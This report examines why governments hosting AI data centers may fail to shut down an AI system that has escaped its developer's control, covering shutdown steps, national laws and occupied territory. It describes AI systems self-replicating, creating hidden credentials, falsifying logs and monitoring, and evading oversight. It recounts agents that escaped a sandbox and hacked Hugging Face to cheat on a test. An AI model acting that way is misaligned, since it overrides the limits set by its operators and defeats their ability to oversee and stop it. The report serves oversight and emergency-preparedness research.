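# States unable to act against AI infrastructure on their territory

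## How a hosted AI system is switched off, and where a government can fail

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Small models run on phones and laptops, but the most capable ones run on servers, often rented, in data centers, and people and other programs use them over the internet. A model run this way is a hosted AI system, and its host state is the state whose recognized territory contains the servers. If the system began to do serious harm and its developer could not stop it, the host state's government would be the natural authority to step in. That government might be willing to act and still fail because it has no law that lets an official order a shutdown, no staff who can find the right machines, or no control over the district where the data center stands.

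No government is publicly known to have been unable to act against an AI system on its territory. The nearest evidence comes from piracy, criminal web hosting, scam compounds, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, where states have lacked the means to deal with a danger on their own. How much of this evidence applies to AI depends on what is physically required to stop an AI system.

### The companies between the model and the plug

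A data center is a building full of servers, with its own cooling, power equipment and network links. The company that developed the model may run it there or license it to another firm, the deployer, which runs it for its own purposes. The servers often belong to a cloud provider, which rents out computing by the hour. In colocation, customers own their machines and rent only space, power and connections from the data center's operator.

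Traffic leaves the building through upstream providers, which are companies that carry another network's traffic to the rest of the internet. It sometimes also leaves through internet exchanges, where many networks swap traffic directly. A network run by one operator is called an autonomous system, and it has a number that other networks use to route traffic to it. A utility supplies the electricity, and the site has batteries and generators in case the grid fails.

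Several companies can each shut down a hosted AI system or cut it off. The developer or deployer can end the program, the cloud provider can close the account and turn off the rented machines, and the data center's operator can unplug a rack. An upstream network provider can stop carrying the traffic, and the utility can cut power to the whole site. But Axios pointed out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that very powerful systems run across many machines, so they have no single off switch.

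These switches either shut the system down or isolate it. Shutdown stops the computation by ending the program or cutting the power. Isolation cuts the network links, but the machines may keep running. Isolation can be enough to halt the damage, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that a contained system may survive for a while, so long as it cannot operate freely. Someone then has to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, because restoring the links to an intact system restarts the emergency. A hostile system might also have left dormant copies on other devices.

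The emergency considered here is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, applies the term only when the system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. RAND's definition is more useful for a host state, which would want to act well before that point. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, and separates loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdown. In cases of misuse or breakdown, the authorities can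 order the owner to act. Once the owner has lost control, the order has to go to whoever runs the machines, the network or the power supply.

### Six steps, and how each can fail

A white paper by Colgan and colleagues for Brown University ranks the possible responses from the most precise to the bluntest and most expensive. It covers the United States, but other countries have the same kinds of company between an AI model and its electricity supply.

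| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and canceling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
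| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Upstream providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers in another country |

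Detection, the first step, is unreliable even at companies that work hard on it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that the monitor missed half of them in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight.

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the upper steps all fail even though nobody refuses to act. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, so no complete list of its access exists, and it feeds the firm false logs.

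A host state may have little control over the first three steps, because they belong to private firms that may be in another country. The United States did have that control in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One order to one company was enough because the developer was American and still controlled its models. A government with only the building on its territory has to start at the fourth step.

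The last step, cutting grid power, is weak even though it looks the most certain. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. American officials now count on this ability. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to run on their own generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October let a power distributor direct its largest customers to backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). A government that cuts the grid connection still has to get someone inside to stop the generators, or wait for the fuel to run out.

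Before anyone can switch off a hosted AI system, they have to find the hardware it runs on. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) put this search first in their list of emergency measures and suggest, for instance, tracing the system's internet address. They consider shutdown fairly straightforward if the system is confined to data centers, but doubt that it is feasible once the system has spread across personal computers.

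The search is harder than public images of giant AI campuses suggest. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to produce one. A country may well have a building that could run a leading model even if it never trains one.

### The timing condition

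All of this takes time, and the system may be able to move. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. With the physical steps added, the condition for success is:

*time to find + time to decide + time to reach the site + time to cut it off < time the system needs to re-establish itself elsewhere*

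Suppose, using invented figures, that a system needs 30 hours to rent new servers, copy itself and start again. The host state's engineers need 8 hours to find the building, its officials need 4 to decide, and a team needs 3 to get there and 1 to switch off the machines. That takes 16 hours in total, so the state switches off the machines 14 hours before the system could start again elsewhere.

Each of these examples changes one figure and keeps the others the same. If no law covers the case and officials need 20 hours to find a judge and draft an order, the total is 32 hours, by which time the system is gone. If the country has no engineers who can trace the system and the search takes 26 hours, the total is 34. If an armed group holds the road, the time to reach the site has no upper limit. If the team can only cut the grid connection and the generators have fuel for another 24 hours, the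 total is 40.

Isolating the system can still prevent failure in that last case. Suppose the upstream providers cut the links at hour 13, one hour after the decision. If they have closed every path, the system can no longer copy itself out, and it matters much less that the generators run until hour 40.

The example assumes that the system starts copying itself at the same moment the government starts to respond, which favours the government. The system may already have begun copying itself before anyone noticed. If it starts only when it detects a threat, the authorities have time to prepare, provided they can do so without alerting it. The time needed to decide is also uncertain, because Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could lengthen the delay by falsifying the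 monitoring data or by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

One incident that comes close has a documented timeline. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models ran as agents (programs that plan and act using software tools) inside a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the sandbox on July 8 through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its production systems, and went from running code on one worker machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

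Hugging Face stopped the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and canceling the stolen credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which the last action the company could later reconstruct took place at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company described an autonomous AI attacker and stated that it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

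OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 set off an investigation, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the investigation had found. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own. By then, a full week had passed since the last recovered action.

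A victim can therefore protect itself without tracing the attack. But Hugging Face isolated only its own systems, and the computation continued elsewhere. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's test environment were still taking administrator control of a cluster in the company's own research network. OpenAI had full legal control of its machines and every reason to hurry, yet by its own account it did not halt the test runs until about July 20, or all work with the main model until July 25. It found and shut down another version from the same family on July 29.

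A monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios reports that OpenAI's responders now pause flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The agents took over a customer's poorly secured application on Modal, a cloud service, and reached Hugging Face from there. A state asked to cut off that visible machine would have cut off only a relay, while the models kept running at OpenAI. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. A national response team would need a similar setup ready in advance.

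A system that was hiding on servers in a country with few specialists would probably take longer than a week to trace. The agents in this case were trying to cheat on a test, not escape a shutdown, and both companies had skilled staff who cooperated once they were in touch.

### Kinds of inability

A government can be unable to stop an AI system in four ways. Legal inability means that no official has the power to order the stop, or to order it fast enough. Institutional inability means that the power exists in law but no agency has the people, procedures or contacts to use it in time. Technical inability means that nobody the government can call on is able to find the system or cut it off. Territorial inability means that the government lacks effective control over the place where the servers are.

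Only the last of these is confined to states in conflict or with disputed borders. Colgan and colleagues conclude that even the United States could not legally cut the power to a runaway system quickly.

Perez had two language models independently classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the main thing missing was legal authority in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agents. The incidents come from a public database and concern companies and users more than states, so the proportions are only a rough guide. They still suggest that, for agents, passing a shutdown law would solve less of a host state's problem than training people to carry out a shutdown.

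A government is unwilling, rather than unable, to act if it has the legal authority, engineers and access to switch off the servers but leaves them running because it profits from them or welcomes their effect on a rival. If it claims that it can't act, that is feigned inability. From abroad, unwillingness and inability can look identical for days because the servers stay on in both cases. The difference matters because providing engineers, a draft law or a security escort can help only if the government lacks them and is willing to act.

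## Legal powers, regulators and response teams where data centers are growing fast

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025 (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). The country also has most of the leading developers and several well-funded security agencies. If US officials lack the legal power to stop an escaped AI system in time, newer host states probably lack it too.

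### The American baseline

In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues find that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power quickly. They assume a fairly modest emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut the software down. If the private firms involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts. In a catastrophe that threatened civilization, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

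Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to disconnect an AI system could fail, including difficulty physically locating the system, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), electricity law makes no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site from the grid, or for a computing facility whose activity endangers people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the system could have copied itself.

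American law does let agencies halt operations quickly in other fields. Perez cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded every Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect in March 2019, within days of the second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It did not need a court order because Congress had already given it emergency authority over aircraft.

No American agency has comparable authority over a running AI system. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 was an export-control measure. A week earlier, an executive order had divided AI security tasks among five senior officials, none of whom took part in the halt.

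In July 2026, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop running a model, end access to it, suspend a particular use or shut the system down. Perez points out that none of these measures covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would give such an order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues object that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

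### Who stops AI systems now

Perez's incident study also gives some idea of who, if anyone, stops harmful AI systems. It draws on the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the questions, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm and analyzed the remaining 1,213. For each of these, the models recorded what had stopped the system and whether stopping it had been feasible.

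Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, 58 were orders by agencies or other executive bodies, 41 were court orders, and 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system. In the other 34, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off, which is the kind of stop a host state would be requesting if it turned to a data center or cloud company.

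The models found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had the means and did not use them. In 506, the technology already existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it. In the remaining 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled the disagreements under a procedure written before the full set was resolved, and personally decided the ones that involved agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so it probably misses many quiet, successful stops. The high count of legal gaps depends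 on a coding rule that treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

The figures for agents are weaker evidence about hosted AI systems than they first appear. Of the 632 cases in which something was missing, 35 involved agents. Technology was missing in 30 of these and legal authority in five. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the Grok chatbot, which kept inserting the same political topic into its answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The data include very little about systems that try to move to other servers.

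### What AI laws allow

Perez also examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. Seven of them contain a binding requirement or power to stop.

| Instrument | Who can order or carry out a stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers and human overseers can interrupt a high-risk system; public authorities can have a system or model withdrawn from the market | The system in operation, but only by private hands; market availability by public order |
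| California AI Transparency Act | The provider revokes a license; public lawyers can sue to compel it | One licensee's use |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Regulators, if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious | The service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | The provider, on discovering a major security threat; regulators | The service |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | The system in operation |
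| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation finds a violation | The service |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers; state agencies | The system in operation |

Korea's older act comes closest to an emergency power. An agency head can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, unless they have good cause not to comply. Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies hold the power and no institution exists to exercise it.

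None of the forty instruments mentions the servers a system runs on, the chips inside them or the electricity supply. This omission matters most when a developer has lost control of its system and cannot carry out an order it receives.

The survey covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, so it leaves out telecommunications, cybersecurity and electricity laws. An official without an AI law would look to those first. Malaysia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Indonesia each arrange the powers under such laws differently.

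### Malaysia

AMRO, the economic monitoring body for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, estimated in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that Malaysia had 0.86 to 1 gigawatt of data center capacity at the end of 2025, and projected 3 to 4 gigawatts by 2029. Most of the capacity is in the state of Johor, which borders Singapore and had almost none in 2020. By the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 megawatts in operation, 602 under construction and 2,486 planned, according to *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026). Its operating capacity nearly equals Singapore's 1,118 megawatts, which EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* ranks second in Asia Pacific, behind Tokyo.

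Much of the money is foreign. The law firm Pinsent Masons names TikTok, Nvidia and Microsoft among the investors in Johor, and AMRO notes that Malaysia appeals to both American and Chinese companies as neutral ground. Outsiders cannot always tell whose machines are in a building. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a directory entry based on satellite images and company statements, estimates that one Johor campus grew from 50 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 473 in October 2026. The campus holds computing power equal to about 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown. Malaysian officials may well know the owner, but if they had to find out during an emergency, the search would leave them less time for the shutdown.

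Malaysia has fairly systematic rules for building data centers, covering planning permission, location, and the efficient use of power and water. AMRO judges them more comprehensive than those in Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam. Such rules are of little help once a data center is running, but they can stop one from being built. About 30 percent of the data center applications submitted in Johor between June and October 2024 were rejected, mostly because the operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably.

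The government is now working on that later stage. In November 2026, Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the trade minister was considering a law to monitor data center operations and the use of chips. A separate AI bill would impose stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight on high-risk systems. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that it is expected to reach parliament early in 2027. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has presented the bill as a response to systems that might act against human instructions and avoid being switched off.

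Gobind also told parliament that Malaysia was developing crisis protocols, mandatory response mechanisms and an AI safety institute. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) gives his examples as companion chatbots and children's emotional dependence on them. The partner ministries are those for health and for women and families. A protocol written for those risks would not necessarily cover how to shut down servers in Johor.

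Older laws might fill part of the gap. In a public emergency, section 266 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 lets the king or a minister he authorizes suspend a communications license, take temporary control of a licensee's network or withdraw use of that network. The government could therefore isolate a site by acting on the network companies that serve it. The section may not cover a colocation operator that provides only space and electricity. The Cyber Security Act 2024 lets the head of the National Cyber Security Agency direct an organization's response to an incident, but only if the authorities have designated it as critical infrastructure.

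Malaysia's national incident-response team, MyCERT, has handled computer emergencies since 1997. The country's best-known recent test was an attack on its airport operator in March 2025. The attackers demanded $10 million, the prime minister refused to pay, and staff at Kuala Lumpur's main airport wrote flight details on whiteboards. The airport operator wanted help and controlled its own computers. In a loss of control over an AI system, MyCERT might have to deal with a foreign data-center tenant that did not know anything was wrong.

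Skilled staff are also scarce. AMRO estimates that most data centers create only 30 to 50 permanent jobs, and describes a shortage of graduates who can manage the hardware. About 60 percent of the 1.8 million Malaysians who work abroad are in Singapore. Johor's data centers sometimes call on staff from Singapore for urgent support. This is normally an advantage, but in an emergency the shutdown could depend on a technician who is still in Singapore.

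### Vietnam

Vietnam has much less capacity but a clearer law. In April 2024, Viettel, a telecommunications company owned by the Ministry of Defense, opened a 30-megawatt data center at Hoa Lac, then the largest in the country. Viettel and other state-linked telecommunications firms own much of the sector, so the government can often give instructions as an owner as well as a regulator.

The AI law took effect in March 2026. Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and to notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment when necessary. Perez stresses that the agencies do not have to wait for the company to fail to act, and calls this the most complete division of duties for stopping an AI system in any national instrument surveyed.

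The authorities can use their power under Article 12 only after a serious incident. Article 35 lets them seek the suspension or termination of a system they judge might cause serious harm, but only if it was already running when the law took effect. Those systems have 12 months to comply with the new rules, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. If a system was introduced later, officials with good evidence that it is preparing to escape may still have to argue about whether a serious incident has occurred.

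It is also unclear how well the responsible agencies would work together. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads on the AI law, while the Ministry of Public Security took over network security in a government reorganization in early 2025. One ministry could therefore order a system suspended while another does the technical work of isolating it.

Vietnam has some experience of quickly isolating a compromised company. In March 2024, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key) disabled VNDirect, one of the country's largest brokerages. The stock exchanges cut their connections to the firm, and it resumed trading about a week later. However, the exchanges knew which company to disconnect and could close their direct links to it themselves.

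### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has shown that a government can stop a great deal of computing without having a large AI industry. Under its communications law as of 2022, the prosecutor general could order operators to suspend service. In urgent cases, the head of the security service could act immediately and notify prosecutors within 24 hours. On January 5, 2022, during violent unrest, the authorities shut off internet access across most of the country and kept it largely off for about five days.

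At the time, Kazakhstan was one of the main centers of Bitcoin mining, in which large halls of computers perform calculations to earn the currency. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that it supplied about 18 percent of the network's computing power in August 2021. When the connections went down, the network's total computing power fell by roughly a tenth. Later that month, the state grid company cut electricity to mining sites because of a power shortage.

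That is probably the closest any government has come to switching off data centers on a national scale, but mines are easy to shut down because they rarely have backup generators and mining software does not move elsewhere when it loses power. The internet shutdown also cut off banks, businesses and residents, and would have hindered any response team that needed outside help. A government with this power can satisfy the legal part of the timing condition in minutes. To avoid disconnecting the whole country, it also needs engineers who can find a single system.

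In Kazakhstan, the state-owned company that runs the national response team, KZ-CERT, also operates the central system for managing the country's telecommunications networks. This is an advantage because in many countries, the people who identify a dangerous server would first have to persuade a separate regulator or a private network company to act.

### Indonesia and the attack of June 2024

Indonesia's powers mostly concern what people in the country can reach online. The law on electronic information and transactions lets the government block unlawful content or order companies to block it. In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok after the chatbot produced sexualized images of real people, but the model kept running on servers abroad. If a dangerous system were running inside Indonesia, blocking Indonesian users' access to it would not stop it from reaching targets elsewhere.

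The most informative test of Indonesia's response capacity came in June 2024, at the temporary national data center in Surabaya. Many ministries and local governments kept their systems there while the government built a permanent center. A subsidiary of the state-controlled company Telkom ran the site for the communications ministry, so the government clearly had legal authority over the machines.

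According to the national cyber agency, BSSN, attempts to disable the security software began at 23:15 on June 17. The attackers started installing malicious files and deleting important ones at 00:54 on June 20. An alert team might have noticed the attempts and isolated the system during the almost 50 hours in between, but the defenders did not.

The ransomware, a variant called Brain Cipher, disrupted services at more than 200 government institutions. Passengers queued at airports because immigration systems were down, and the immigration service moved its system to Amazon's cloud to restore it. Scholarship applicants had to resubmit documents. On June 24 the government publicly confirmed the attack and disclosed an $8 million ransom demand, which it refused to pay.

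Recovery was slow because most of the data in the Surabaya center had not been backed up. The head of BSSN told parliament that the share was about 98 percent. The communications minister said backup had been optional and many agencies had not bought it because of their budgets. President Joko Widodo ordered an audit, and the government promised to make backups compulsory. On July 3, the attackers apologized and released the decryption key for free. A senior ministry official responsible for digital systems resigned the next day.

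The state accepted responsibility for the problem from the start but lacked the institutional and technical capacity to handle it. The case is only a partial guide to shutting down an AI system. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack by demanding money, and the hard part is restoring data, whereas an escaped AI system might stay hidden and the hard part would be stopping it.

The missing backups would still matter in an AI emergency. If officials learned that a dangerous system was running on a shared government site like the one in Surabaya, they could lose immigration, licensing and school records by cutting the power. They would have good reason to hesitate, and the time they spent weighing the damage would count as time to decide. A state with tested backups could act on weaker evidence because it would risk losing less.

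Perez describes a railway accident that shows the danger of stopping one part of a system without knowing what depends on it. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire in the lead locomotive of a parked oil train. They shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following railway instructions. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Data centers have similar hidden connections, so a response team would want a list of what shares the building, the power feed and the network before it receives an order to shut any of them down.

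### Data embassies

A government can also sign away powers it already has. Normally, a foreign company's data center falls under the law of the country where it stands. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. That is a security risk for American firms, but a host government would need the same power to make an operator shut down an escaped system.

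A data embassy is a set of servers that a state keeps abroad under its own law. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential government records in a Luxembourg data center so that the state can keep functioning if it loses its servers at home. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter the protected space.

Copies of a population register are unlikely to endanger anyone, but the arrangement becomes riskier if a host state extends similar protection to commercial computing. Under a 2018 decree, Bahrain applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to data the customer stores in Bahraini data centers. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law with several kinds of data embassy, including one in which a commercial provider could host customers under a foreign state's law. Such rules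 are meant to attract investors who worry about local courts and police.

If a dangerous system were running in a protected server room, the host state's engineers might be unable to enter while its diplomats looked for someone abroad who could let them in. The host could still ask network companies and the electric utility to cut the building's connections and power from outside, unless it had promised to maintain those services. But that could also disconnect every other tenant, and the building's generators would keep the machines running.

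Diplomatic law offers two models for emergency entry. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host state's agents may enter an embassy only with the consent of the head of mission, and the text makes no exception for fire. The 1963 convention on consular relations lets them assume consent in case of "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action." A data-embassy agreement could adopt the consular rule and specify that an AI system outside its operator's control counts as such a disaster. It could also name a contact who must answer at any hour, and allow the host state to isolate the system before its agents enter.

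The host has a further reason to keep some control over foreign servers, because they can endanger it even when it has little say in what they do. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. Brookings cites Iranian state media's claim that the Revolutionary Guards chose the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

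### What cybersecurity indices measure

The best-known ranking of national preparedness is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The index awards up to 20 points each for law, technical measures, organization, capacity development and cooperation. Governments answer a questionnaire and submit evidence, which the agency checks. A country can earn points for having a cybercrime law, a national response team, a strategy, training courses and agreements with other states.

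The 2024 edition put 46 countries in the top tier for scoring at least 95 out of 100. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam were among them, and Kazakhstan was one tier lower. The agency published the results in September 2024, less than three months after the attack in Surabaya. Indonesia had most of the laws and institutions that the index counts, but its main government data center had almost no backups.

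One serious failure doesn't prove that the index has no predictive value. Countries with high scores may recover faster on average, and a country without a response team would probably have done worse than Indonesia. Large countries attract more attacks, so simply comparing scores with incidents is misleading. A proper test would compare countries' scores with the time they took to detect and contain similar attacks, but governments seldom publish those times in a comparable form. The index also places so many states in its top tier that it can't distinguish well between them.

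The National Cyber Security Index, which Estonia's e-Governance Academy maintains, bases its scores on public evidence such as laws, official documents and websites. This makes the scores easier for outsiders to check, but a published plan is not evidence that staff can follow it outside working hours.

Neither index measures how long a country would need to find a rented server, obtain a valid order, get a team to the building and cut off the right machines. A government could measure most of this in a drill. It could rent a server through an ordinary reseller, leave a harmless program running on it, and give the response team only the server's internet address. Officials would time each step until the team stopped the program, and would learn which step took longest.

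## Servers in occupied, unrecognized and ungoverned territory

Malaysia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Indonesia all control the territory where their data centers are. A government that has lost control of a district gains little from a better law or a trained response team, because nobody it sends can reach the building. Most governments have both legal title to their territory and effective control of it, but international lawyers distinguish the two. Effective control means actual power over the territory, whoever holds the title.

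When a recognized government does not control part of its territory, it can agree to shut down an AI system hosted there but cannot carry out the shutdown. The authority in control could quickly send someone to the building, but foreign governments may refuse to deal with it because a request might imply that they accept its rule. The companies that carry the territory's internet traffic could cut the system off from outside, but they may be under a third government's jurisdiction.

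| Place | Recognized government | Authority on the ground | Who could cut the main network links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kherson city, June to October 2022 | Ukraine | Russian forces | Russian carriers |
| Crimea since July 2017 | Ukraine | Russia | Russian carriers |
| Transnistria | Moldova | An unrecognized administration that Russia supports | Carriers in Moldova and Ukraine |
| Abkhazia | Georgia | An administration that Russia and a few other states recognize | Mainly Russian carriers |
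| Sanaa, Yemen | The government based in Aden | The Houthi movement | TeleYemen and its foreign suppliers |

### What an occupier owes

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory counts as occupied once a hostile army has established its authority there and can exercise it. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) shows that this requires more than the presence of troops. Ugandan troops fought in eastern Congo from 1998 and left in 2003. The court found that Uganda had occupied only the district of Ituri, where its commander had created a new province and appointed the governor.

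Uganda acknowledged that it had "administrative control" of Kisangani Airport, but the court did not consider it the occupier there. It reached the same conclusion about areas run by Congolese rebel movements, because the evidence did not show that Uganda controlled the rebels. A government whose soldiers guard a data center would therefore be an occupier only if they had also replaced the local government's authority with their own.

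Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to do everything it can to restore and ensure public order and safety, and to respect the country's existing laws unless absolutely prevented. The International Court of Justice held Uganda, as the occupier of Ituri in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, responsible for its soldiers' abuses and for "any lack of vigilance" in preventing abuses by others there, including rebel groups acting on their own account. When the two countries failed to agree on compensation, the court required Uganda to prove that any particular injury in Ituri was not caused by its failures as an occupier (International Court of Justice, 2022). The court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, according to CounterVortex's *ICJ*.

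An occupier would have difficulty defending itself under this rule if it knew that a hosted AI system was disabling hospitals in the occupied territory and left it running. The position is less clear if the hospitals are abroad, because Article 43 concerns safety inside the occupied territory. Ireland offers one way to close that gap by citing the vigilance finding in support of due diligence, a state's duty to take feasible steps against serious harm to other states from its territory. In Ireland's view, the duty also covers cyber operations by anyone within the state's jurisdiction, and what is feasible depends partly on the state's capacity and knowledge. Other governments dispute that due diligence is binding in cyberspace.

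Article 53 lets an occupying army seize equipment for transmitting news, even if it is privately owned, and the army could use this power in a shutdown. It must return the equipment and pay compensation when peace is made. Routers and cables fit the article's description well, but a rack of AI chips fits it less clearly. The article allows seizure without requiring it, so an occupier could also take over a valuable AI system and keep it running.

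Russian troops seized network equipment in the Ukrainian city of Kherson in the spring of 2022, after searching internet providers' offices. The Ukrainian company Ukrtelecom reported in September 2014 that its assets in Sevastopol, in Crimea, had been forcibly transferred to a newly created company. Such a transfer is hard to reconcile with a duty to return the assets.

A neighboring state can't justify sending in troops by the government's lack of control alone. Uganda's military leadership noted in its written case for staying in Congo that successive Congolese governments had not effectively controlled the whole country. The International Court of Justice found that the operation's stated aims did not fit the legal concept of self-defense.

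### What the government that lost control still owes

The recognized government also keeps some duties. The main authority is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), which four men brought after a court in Transnistria convicted them. Transnistria is a strip of eastern Moldova that broke away in a war in the early 1990s. The European Court accepted that Moldova had no effective control there, but held that it still had to take the diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures that were in its power and lawful under international law. A Council of Europe paper explains that the state keeps its jurisdiction over the lost territory, but its obligations shrink to this positive duty to take what measures it can.

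The court declined to list the measures Moldova should have taken, but ruled that it had not done enough after May 2001, when one of the men was free and the others were still in prison. Some dissenting judges thought Moldova had been too passive ever since the 1992 ceasefire, while others thought it had met its obligations throughout. In a later case about Romanian-language schools that the Transnistrian authorities had closed, the court found that Moldova had done enough because it had helped the schools reopen on land it controlled.

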